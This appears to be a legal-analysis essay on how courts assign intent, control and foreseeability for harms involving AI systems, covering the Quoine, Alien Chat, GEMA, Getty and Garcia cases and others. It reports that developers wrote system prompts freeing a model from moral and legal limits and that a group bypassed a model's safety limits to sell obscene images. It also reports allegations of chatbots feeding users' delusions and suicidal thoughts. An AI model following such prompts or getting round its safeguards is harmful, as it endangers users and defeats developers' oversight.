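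"Deterministic" is a poor dividing line because the court's definition combines repeatable output with rules written by a person. With random word choice turned off, a language model will in principle always give the same answer to the same question, although nobody wrote the rule that produces it. A program that chooses at random among three prices typed in by its programmer is not deterministic, yet the programmer knows every price it can offer. Boonen's knowledge was informative because he had chosen the price. A court considering a trained model should therefore ask whether anybody made a comparable choice.

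Suppose an electronics wholesaler tells an AI agent to buy surplus stock at the lowest prices it can find. A supplier's website lists laptops at €9 instead of €900, and the agent orders 500 overnight.

The engineers who trained the model are poor substitutes for Boonen because they have never heard of the wholesaler and wrote no rule about laptops. If their knowledge were the test, the supplier would nearly always lose. The manager who gave the agent its instructions is a better substitute. The majority's judgment allows this, since it also refers to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". The relevant period would then run from the manager's instructions to the order, so any warnings that staff received in between would count.

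Under the majority's test, the manager's instructions would matter most. A manager who asks for the lowest prices is not trying to profit from mistakes, because such a search mainly turns up clearance sales, so the supplier would probably lose. If the manager had told the agent to look for pricing errors and order before the seller noticed, the supplier would have a strong case, even though the manager had never heard of these laptops. Under Lord Mance's test, the supplier would probably succeed either way, provided the wholesaler had not resold the laptops, because any buyer who saw the price would have recognised the error.

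Many agents, unlike Boonen's software, also keep a written log of their reasoning. If the log records €9 as a probable mistake, the supplier will argue that the wholesaler knew. That argument is weak if no employee read the log, because an AI system is not a person whose knowledge the law can attribute to the company. Reed and colleagues add that a model's explanation of its own reasoning may be plausible without being true. The log is better evidence of what the wholesaler would have found by looking, which is relevant to whether it ought to have known. Singapore law also treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, so a company that turned off its price warnings to stay ignorant would gain little.

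UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, has produced a model law on automated contracting. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the user of a system is responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This is a sensible starting point, but a model law has no force until a country adopts it. The rule also leaves the problem in *Quoine* unresolved when the other party is using software too.

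### Alien Chat and intent inferred from design

Chinese criminal courts have had to decide what the developers of an AI service intended. Alien Chat was a companion app on which users talked to AI characters. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), a newspaper report, describes the trial court's findings. The developers connected the app to foreign language models and launched it in June 2023. By the time the case began, it had more than 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Police arrested two of the developers in April 2024.

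In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, explains how the court inferred intent. The developers' system prompts, the standing instructions to the model, allowed explicit sexual content and permitted the model to be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The app's review mechanism checked only the characters' backgrounds, not what users typed or what the model replied. The court also found that the developers had promoted the app with popularity rankings and rewards.

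The prompts are the best of this evidence, because the developers wrote them and they describe the kind of output that followed. The gap in the review mechanism is more ambiguous, since a small company might leave such a gap to save money. The prosecution also had a sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users. Examiners classed 3,618 of the segments, or 29 per cent, as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users, so it is hard to call the content a rare malfunction. But a count made after the arrests does not establish what the developers knew while the app was running, and paying users may not have been typical.

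Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, gave a different account in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). He said that his client had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual content anyway. Yet by his own account the prompt contained a statement that explicit sexual content was to be expected. On appeal he asked for experiments to test whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic output. Experiments would be useful, but "necessarily" is too strict a test. If a prompt raised the share of obscene chats from 5 per cent to 30, it would have caused most of them without making any particular chat certain to be obscene. The experiments would also provide better evidence of causation than of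 what the developers wanted.

Zhou also argued that users had steered the conversations, which were private. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, similarly argued that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users generate the content, and he questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users. This objection is serious if the developers only helped, but much weaker if they produced the material themselves.

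A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, took the view that developers can be producers of obscene images. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, describes six people who bypassed a model's safety limits, wrote character cards and added an image generator. Their service produced more than 370,000 still images. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the commands. The court replied that users could act only within the technical framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It imposed sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

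As in the Hamm case about the beauty clinic's chatbot, this was control over the range of outputs, not over each one. The argument about the framework would be too broad by itself, because every chatbot confines its users to a framework that somebody else built. The reasoning is persuasive in Yuyao because the defendants had deliberately removed the safeguards and sold the output.

On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court decided the Alien Chat appeal, upholding both sentences but changing the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. It had adjourned the case in January to consider expert evidence and held another hearing in May. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) traces how the alleged offence had changed for one defendant. Police detained him for producing obscene material, prosecutors charged him with disseminating it, and the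 trial court convicted him of producing it. The authorities evidently found it hard to say whether a developer makes a model's output or passes it on. The trial court had accepted that private chats lacked the character of dissemination, so the appeal court's reasons for adding that offence are important, but press reports on the judgment give only the outcome.

### Proposals to infer culpability from a system

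In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a general method for cases like these that does not make the AI system a legal person. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as evidence of intent by the people behind it, its ability to predict as evidence of their foresight, and its safety measures as evidence of their care. The court would then map how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility accordingly.

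Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is poor evidence that the user knew of the copying. The developer can argue that the agent is a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look beyond the agents' behaviour to the human choices that shaped it.

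Safety measures are the most convincing part of the proposal, because people choose them. The Shanghai trial court reasoned similarly about Alien Chat's review mechanism. Inferring intent from the pursuit of goals is riskier. An agent may copy a database because its training rewarded finished reports, even though everyone involved would have objected to the copying. Alignment research exists largely because systems can pursue aims that their developers did not want, so a court that attributed those aims to the developers would sometimes convict people for accidents as if they had intended them. Relying on the ability to predict has a similar weakness, since a model may contain information about a danger that nobody at the company asked it about.

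Reed and colleagues cite the proposal to support dividing responsibility, but they also describe knowledge as split between developers, deployers and users, which makes the inference difficult. One company may keep its knowledge of a risk confidential for commercial reasons, or the risk may arise only when two companies' technologies interact. In the market report example, the developer may know that its agents tend to copy databases but not that this user wants a report, while the user knows about the report but not the tendency. Adding their knowledge together would produce a guilty mind that neither of them had.

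A system's behaviour is much better evidence of knowledge once somebody has seen it. If a developer's own tests show agents copying protected databases and the developer releases the agents unchanged, a court can find that the developer knew of that type of behaviour without attributing any thoughts to the software. That finding would still not prove that the developer wanted the copying.

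## Control over a particular output

A company that says it could not control its AI system usually means that nobody could have decided what the particular output would be. Copyright offices and courts have examined this kind of control most closely, because a person is the author of a text or picture only if that person decided how it would read or look. So far they have mostly found that users have too little control to be authors. They also have to decide who is responsible when an output copies somebody else's work, and they have mostly found that developers have enough control to have infringed.

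### Prompts and authorship in the United States

Copyright protects expression, not ideas. Anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, and each painter owns the copyright only in their own version. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office applied this distinction to AI. It concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control to be the output's authors, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system largely determines how to express them.

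The Office illustrated this by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of style instructions. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The system filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

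Some commenters compared a user who keeps revising a prompt until the picture is right to a painter who keeps adding paint. The Copyright Office replied that the user is only rolling the dice again and picking a result. That comparison isn't quite right, because revising a prompt changes the odds, unlike rolling dice again. Adding "seen from behind" makes a visible face much less likely. The Office argued more convincingly that the system still determines the lines, shapes and shading, which copyright protects, however far the user narrows the range.

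The Office did not require authors to predict their results. Jackson Pollock could not foresee where each drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and his own movements put the paint on the canvas. Yet the Office also treated the variety of pictures from one prompt as a sign that users lack control. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some generators let a user get nearly the same picture every time by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random process. That user can repeat the picture but still has not chosen details such as the cat's breed.

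Users keep the copyright in expression they supply themselves, but controlling one element of a picture does not give them ownership of the rest. One artist drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible and excluded the realistic nose, lips and lighting that the system had added.

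The courts have confirmed that an author must be human, but they have not yet said how much control a human author needs. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against him in an opinion by Judge Millett. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) explains that the court expressly left open how much human direction would be enough, because Thaler had claimed no human contribution. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

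Thaler also sought patents that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. An American appeals court rejected this in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court did so in 2023. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the American patent office repeated in November 2025 that AI cannot be an inventor, though human inventors may use it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also insisted on a human inventor in 2024, but it accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. These decisions mostly settle who can be named as the inventor on a patent application.

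*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal trial court in Colorado, raises the question of degree. Jason Allen says he tried more than 600 prompts on the image generator Midjourney before he had a picture he wanted, which he then revised in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register his own revisions, but Allen would not disclaim the part that Midjourney had generated. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. The Office's brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), responds that supplying ideas and choosing among the results did not make Allen the author, however much effort he put in. Allen's comparison has some force, but a photographer who picks the angle, moment and exposure usually determines far more of the picture than someone writing prompts does.

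Allen's suit against the Copyright Office was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A decision may settle less than artists hope, because the judge is reviewing whether the Office acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. If Allen wins, the Office might only have to reconsider his choices in more detail. The facts of a newer suit are better for the artist. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset and had software render it in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*, so the composition was his before any AI system was involved.

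### German and Chinese courts on users' choices

In February 2026, the Munich Local Court (AG München) reached much the same view as the Copyright Office. The claimant had used AI to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them. In *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), the court accepted that a person can be the author of an AI-generated image, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the result.

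None of the logos met that test. The claimant's prompt for the first logo, a laptop with a law book, was two lines long. For the second, an envelope in front of a columned building, he had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. The court found this prompt mostly general, with phrases such as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original", and thought it no different from a written commission to a human designer. It added that copyright rewards creativity, not time or diligence.

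The third logo, a handshake with a bell, was the hardest case because the claimant had chosen one of four suggestions and then revised it repeatedly. He compared himself to a sculptor who checks the statue after each step. The court said that many of his instructions only corrected mistakes, such as the colour of some fingers, and that others left the decision to the AI system, as when he asked it to "make the bell look more artistic". The ruling comes from the lowest level of the German civil courts, but it is more useful than most statements of principle because it examines the actual prompts closely.

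Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise users as authors. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman was its author. A blogger had used the picture to illustrate a poem, and the court ordered her to apologise and pay 500 yuan. The court acknowledged that Li had not drawn the lines himself or told the model exactly how to draw them. But he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and changed both after seeing the first results. Those choices would not have been enough under the Copyright Office's approach, so the court and the Office disagree more about how much control an author needs than about how image generators work.

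Later Chinese courts have required better evidence of those choices. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a chair with butterfly wings because she could not reproduce the process or provide records of it. The Beijing Internet Court itself dismissed a claim to a picture of a cat pendant that year. The claimant had kept no records from the time and offered a simulation made afterwards, which is poor evidence because it shows what a user could have chosen, not what this user chose. These are all first-instance rulings and do not bind other Chinese courts.

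### GEMA, Getty and the developer's side

Developers have argued that the user is responsible for an output because the user asked for it. OpenAI made this argument against GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, in a dispute over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?". The chatbot replied with the lyrics, altered in places, without using its online search. The lyrics had been in the training data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that outputs arise only in response to prompts and that the user therefore created them.

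The Munich Regional Court, which later decided the case about Google's AI Overviews, rejected this on 11 November 2025. It held that OpenAI had *Tatherrschaft*, a criminal-law term for control over the commission of an act. According to lecture slides by the law professor Achim Förster (2026), the court treated the operators as the direct infringers because they determined what the models memorised, whereas users only triggered the copying. The court's press release, as translated in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, adds that the lyrics had been selected as training data and that OpenAI was responsible for the models' architecture.

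The court recognised that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but held that simple prompts do not transfer it. Some of the lawyers' tests used custom versions of the chatbot instructed to act as an expert on song lyrics, but this did not change the result. Cases will be harder when users work around a safeguard, or paste in half a song and ask for the rest.

GEMA also argued that single outputs are unpredictable because words are chosen at random in a separate step after the model has run, and that OpenAI had designed that step and could turn it off. This is a good reply to a developer who says the randomness is outside its control, although turning it off would make an output repeatable without necessarily making it one that anybody chose.

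The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, to disclose how much it had earned from doing so, and to pay damages in an amount yet to be set. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the Regional Court ordered the operator of an AI music generator to stop copying protected songs for training (LG München I (2026)). A developer cannot attribute this copying to its users, because they have no part in training.

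The English High Court considered the same argument in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025. Before the trial ended, Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim that Stable Diffusion's outputs copied its photographs. The remaining dispute over outputs concerned trade marks, because some generated pictures imitated the watermarks that Getty and its iStock service put on photographs. Stability AI argued that users controlled the pictures through their prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held the company responsible because it controlled the training data and could have filtered out watermarked images.

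Getty had the easier case on this point, because hardly anyone who asks for a picture of a beach wants a stock agency's watermark across it, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for song lyrics does want the lyrics. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) describes the result as a liability that model providers cannot shift to users. That description is too broad, because the judge called her findings historic and extremely limited in scope. She found no evidence that any user in Britain had produced a watermark with the later versions of the model.

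The Munich court held that the model itself contained copies of the memorised lyrics, but the English judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point, but the point does not affect who was responsible for the watermarks.

### Whether the two sets of rulings are consistent

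OpenAI could fairly argue that if Allen did not control his picture after 600 prompts, the company could hardly have controlled an answer to a question it had never seen. The Copyright Office wrote that the system is largely responsible for the expression in an output. A developer might conclude that neither developers nor users control the output.

The complaint loses most of its force once both parties face both tests.

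| Legal question | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the author of the output? | Usually not the user in the United States or Germany, sometimes the user in China | Not the developer, according to *Li v. Liu* |
| Who is responsible if it infringes? | Possibly the user, if the user provoked it | The developer, in *GEMA*, and *Getty* |

The rulings require more control for authorship than for infringement, whether the party is a developer or a user. In *Li v. Liu* the court held that the model's designers were not the authors of the disputed picture because they did not intend to make it and had not determined its content. A developer is therefore no better placed than a user to claim authorship. A person can infringe without being an author, as when someone photocopies a novel.

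A developer can control a feature that recurs across a chatbot's outputs without choosing any particular output. Suppose a chatbot, asked for the lyrics of a famous song, includes the real refrain in 90 of 100 answers. The answers differ in their introductions and mistakes, and the developer chose none of them. But the refrain is there because of how the developer trained the model, and without that training it would almost never appear. The developer therefore controls the refrain, which is the one feature the infringement claim depends on.

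Suppose a user asks for a logo with an envelope and a columned building, and all 100 results have both. The user has control over the range of results too, since the prompt specified those elements. But an envelope in front of a building is an idea, which copyright does not protect. Copyright would protect the lines and proportions, which are different in every result, so the authorship claim depends on features the user did not control.

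This reply works best for likely outputs. If the refrain appeared once in 10,000 answers, the developer would have had little more influence over that answer than the user has over the shape of an envelope. A court could still prohibit the copying, but it would be hard to say that the developer controlled the answer. The reply also does not reconcile the Chinese and US positions. The Beijing court regarded repeatedly narrowing the range as a creative act, and the Copyright Office does not.

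Mukherjee and Chang argue that when an AI agent picks its own sources and structure, its choices mix with the user's so thoroughly that nobody can trace them. They would therefore stop trying to separate the contributions and give the copyright to the person who orchestrated the work. This rule would be easier to apply than the Munich Local Court's line-by-line reading of prompts, but it would also give some people exclusive rights over expression they did not choose. That is a serious drawback if those rights are meant to reward creativity.

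### What carries over to injury cases

The infringement rulings mainly help an injured person rebut the argument that the user caused the output by asking for it. If asking for a song's lyrics does not transfer control to the user, neither should asking whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. The exception for provoked outputs has an equivalent in negligence law, where a defendant can argue that the user's conduct was an intervening cause or that the user shares the fault. *Getty* also identifies a decision that a court in an injury case could examine, namely the developer's decision to leave material in the training data that it could have removed.

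The judgment is harder to apply to the standard of care in negligence claims. GEMA could obtain its injunction without proving negligence. German law requires intention or negligence for copyright damages, so the Munich court must have found fault, but OpenAI was dealing with known texts that it had no licence to reproduce. According to the judgment, researchers have no complete method for stopping models from repeating training data. In a negligence claim over bad medical advice, a similar limitation would be central to whether the developer took reasonable care. Dangerous answers are also harder to check for, because a developer can compare outputs with the lyrics of nine songs but has no complete list of dangerous answers.

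The authorship rulings are the least useful in injury cases, although defendants will be tempted to quote them. The Copyright Office found that users lack control over expression, and harm seldom depends on that kind of control. For example, an estate agent might use an image generator to brighten a photograph of a house, then publish the result, which shows a garden that does not exist. The agent is not the author of the garden but could have compared the picture with the house before publishing it, so a buyer who relied on the picture would have good reason to sue the agent.

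## How exactly harm must be foreseeable

A developer cannot predict the exact sentence a chatbot will write to a particular user, but it can often predict the kinds of harm the chatbot's sentences will do. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically the court describes it. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to argue that the particular chain of events was too remote or too novel to anticipate. American negligence law has no precise rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

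### One fire, three descriptions

In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, an AI agent that controls a home's devices turns on an electric stove while the resident sleeps. A flammable object nearby catches fire, and the resident is burned. Suppose also that the resident had told the agent to keep the house warm, that the heating had failed, and that the object was a tea towel.

| Description of the harm | Would a reasonable developer have anticipated it? | Likely result |
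|---|---|---|
| An agent told to keep the house warm replaces the broken heating with the stove and sets fire to a tea towel | Almost certainly not | The claim fails |
| An agent that can operate a stove turns it on while nobody is watching and starts a fire | Probably | The jury decides whether the developer took enough care |
| An agent that controls household devices injures someone | Yes | The claimant clears this hurdle in nearly every case |

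A defendant can make almost any accident look like a freak event by adding details, because each detail makes the described event less likely. If one home in 100,000 has a fire of this sort each year, a developer with two million customers should expect about twenty a year. If a tenth of those fires involve a tea towel, and the heating has broken down in a tenth of the tea-towel fires, only one fire every five years fits the full description, but the developer still has about twenty fires a year to prevent.

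The broadest description, by contrast, covers burns, falls and a resident locked out in the snow, so it would exclude hardly any accident, and a developer could not use it to decide what to do. The middle description is the most useful because it corresponds to a precaution. Requiring the resident's confirmation before the agent turns on a stove would prevent the fire whatever was lying on the stove, so the tea towel doesn't matter. It would not help the resident locked outside, which is a reason to treat being locked out as a different risk.

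Several of the scholars Abungu discusses favour describing the foreseeable harm in fairly general terms. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if they could not have anticipated the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch would ask whether the category of harm was foreseeable. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident that courts will follow any such rule, and two judges could easily disagree about the same accident. Abungu would have judges treat physical injury from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care. That is close to the broadest description in the table. Such breadth is acceptable at the duty stage because Abungu would leave detailed examination of the facts to breach and proximate cause, where a developer could still win.

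### The duty of care in *Garcia*

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and believed he was in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

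The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care because they had no special relationship with him. In Florida a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person's suicide, but can assume one by taking custody and control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son. She relied instead on the company's control over the chatbot, but the judge noted that she had cited no authority for treating that control as equivalent to physical custody.

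Garcia succeeded on a more general rule. The Florida Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Under a later Florida decision, the defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway found many allegations in the complaint that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. She held that by releasing the app to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. They therefore had a duty either to reduce the risk or to ensure that sufficient precautions were taken to protect others from it.

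The order therefore separates control over a person, which the defendants lacked, from control over the release of a product. Nobody could have predicted what the character would say to Sewell, but that did not affect the duty. Under *McCain*, whether the specific injury was foreseeable is a question of proximate cause, which the case never reached.

The court's reasoning is brief for such an important step. The court does not specify which risk the defendants should have foreseen, and foreseeing that a user might take a chatbot too seriously is quite different from foreseeing that the user might die. It also refers to "Defendants" collectively, although Google did not release the app. The court would have had to address both points at trial, but the parties settled, so the order remains only a pleading-stage ruling.

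### App design, ideas and speech

In the same order, Judge Conway had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because Garcia also brought product liability claims. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but they have disagreed about apps. Judge Conway followed a Florida trial court that had allowed a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft because the alleged defect was in the app itself and not in any idea it expressed. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

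She treated four things as design: the lack of age checks, the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She treated sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. This division helps claimants argue that harm was foreseeable, because engineers choose an app's features before release and can consider what each one will do, whereas the content appears later.

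The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This is harder to prove than to allege, because app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024. An age check that enforced this rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Garcia would have had to show that a careful company would have set a higher age limit or given teenagers a different version.

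The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between design and expression illusory, because one cannot discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about some features, such as making a character stutter or write "Uhm", which is both a design decision and part of the character's dialogue. A missing button for reporting a disturbing conversation is much easier to classify as design, since a company could add one without changing what the characters say.

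The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, the American constitutional protection of free speech, barred all the claims. They relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge allowed them to assert this right but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are speech. She also cited a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media, in which Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

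Barrett's question is about control over a particular output. This is a problem for developers, because the more firmly a company insists that nobody chose its chatbot's words, the harder it is to present those words as the company's own expression. Relying on the listeners' rights avoids some of this problem. Goldman thinks the judge was plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only open question is who the speaker is. That is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of "speech", but it does not settle how far the Constitution protects sentences that no person chose.

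### What Google's research was evidence of

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the judge let two claims against it proceed. One treated Google as the maker of a component, which can be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. The founders of Character Technologies had earlier worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. The claim would have failed if they had merely reused similar technology that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the first version of the app's underlying model and supplied computing power that the product could not have existed without.

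Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for whatever another company builds with its model. The order is narrower because it relies on Google's alleged involvement in the integration. A developer that sells identical access to thousands of businesses would have a better defence.

The other claim, aiding and abetting, requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so recklessness or a careless failure to notice it is not enough. A claimant can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, however, and the judge cited a case in which a bank's own investigator had looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. Garcia similarly pointed to Google's internal research. According to the complaint, Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and in 2021 Google had refused to release LaMDA publicly,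 citing its safety and fairness policies. The judge reasoned that if Character.AI was built on that model, Google could plausibly have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The inference depends on treating knowledge of a general danger as knowledge of a specific one. The employees had described a tendency of people who use chatbots, but the claim required knowledge that a particular company's app, launched a year or more later, was defective. Goldman notes that Google may have believed that it or Character Technologies had since dealt with the problem, and evidence of that could have defeated the claim before trial. The research is much stronger evidence for the negligence claim, which requires only that Google should have anticipated harm of that kind.

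To be liable, Google must also have given substantial assistance. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Twitter did not aid terrorists by letting them use a service open to everyone. Judge Conway distinguished that case because Google allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

### The coordinated California cases

Most of what is known about the injury and death suits against OpenAI comes from the parties' own filings. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of them, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the motion for coordination described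 eight of the cases. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

Four of the eight rely on negligence per se, which treats the breach of a statute as carelessness, and cite California's offence of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. This seems to let them avoid arguing about foreseeability, because the legislature has already decided that the conduct is dangerous. But the offence requires a deliberate act, so the claimants may have to identify a person who acted deliberately, the same difficulty the judges faced in *Quoine*.

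The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is procedural and lists the cases it covers. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents claimants, reports in its notice *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* that the court found common questions of law and fact in these suits over GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Coordination may favour general descriptions of the harm, because every case raises the question of what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o before releasing it, while each user's conversations matter only in that user's case. California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but still allows OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

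The number of suits is growing. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count thirteen complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also allege that whistleblowers and other internal critics gave the company reason to know of the dangers. Proof of this would help private claimants too.

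### A killing in Connecticut and a shooting in Florida

A federal ruling about a death in Connecticut came closer to addressing how specific the foreseen risk must be. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. The executor of her estate sued in a California state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause his estate's case because the two suits were so similar.

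Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He wrote that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk the defendant knew or should have known about, and that Soelberg's violence towards himself might not be the same risk as his violence towards his mother. If so, a developer could foresee that a deluded user might harm himself without foreseeing that he might attack someone else.

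This description of the risk is narrower than the "generalized" one in *Garcia*, but the two rulings don't conflict. Seeborg only had to decide whether there was substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one, and a possible difference between the risks was enough for that. A court deciding the merits might well combine the two risks, because encouraging a user's paranoia endangers both the user and the people the user fears, and the same safeguard could protect them all.

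OpenAI's most direct argument that it could not have known what would happen came in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two men. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued in federal court in Florida in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI "should have realized" where the combination of his messages would lead. Orlando Weekly quotes passages that call the chatbot's responses the "foreseeable result" of the system and say that it should have alerted a human. Joshi went further in public, saying that "OpenAI knew this would happen," according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, which also reports that the company denied any wrongdoing.

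OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in September, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi responded in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Neither argument is a finding by the court.

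OpenAI's argument answers only part of the complaint. What the company knew about this user is crucial if Joshi claims it should have reported him. It matters much less if she claims ChatGPT should have refused to help anyone plan an attack, because a company can design refusals without knowing who will ask. The relevant risk is then that some user will seek help with violence, which a developer with hundreds of millions of users could hardly call unexpected.

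Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable developer would have anticipated at the time, so incidents after April 2025 cannot show what OpenAI should have expected before the Florida shooting. They do make it harder for later defendants to argue that similar harm was unforeseeable. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer suit over ChatGPT's alleged part in a North Carolina woman's plot to kill her husband. The complaint does not prove its allegations, but a developer that has read several like it can no longer say that the possibility had not occurred to it.

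### The comparison with *Tarasoff*

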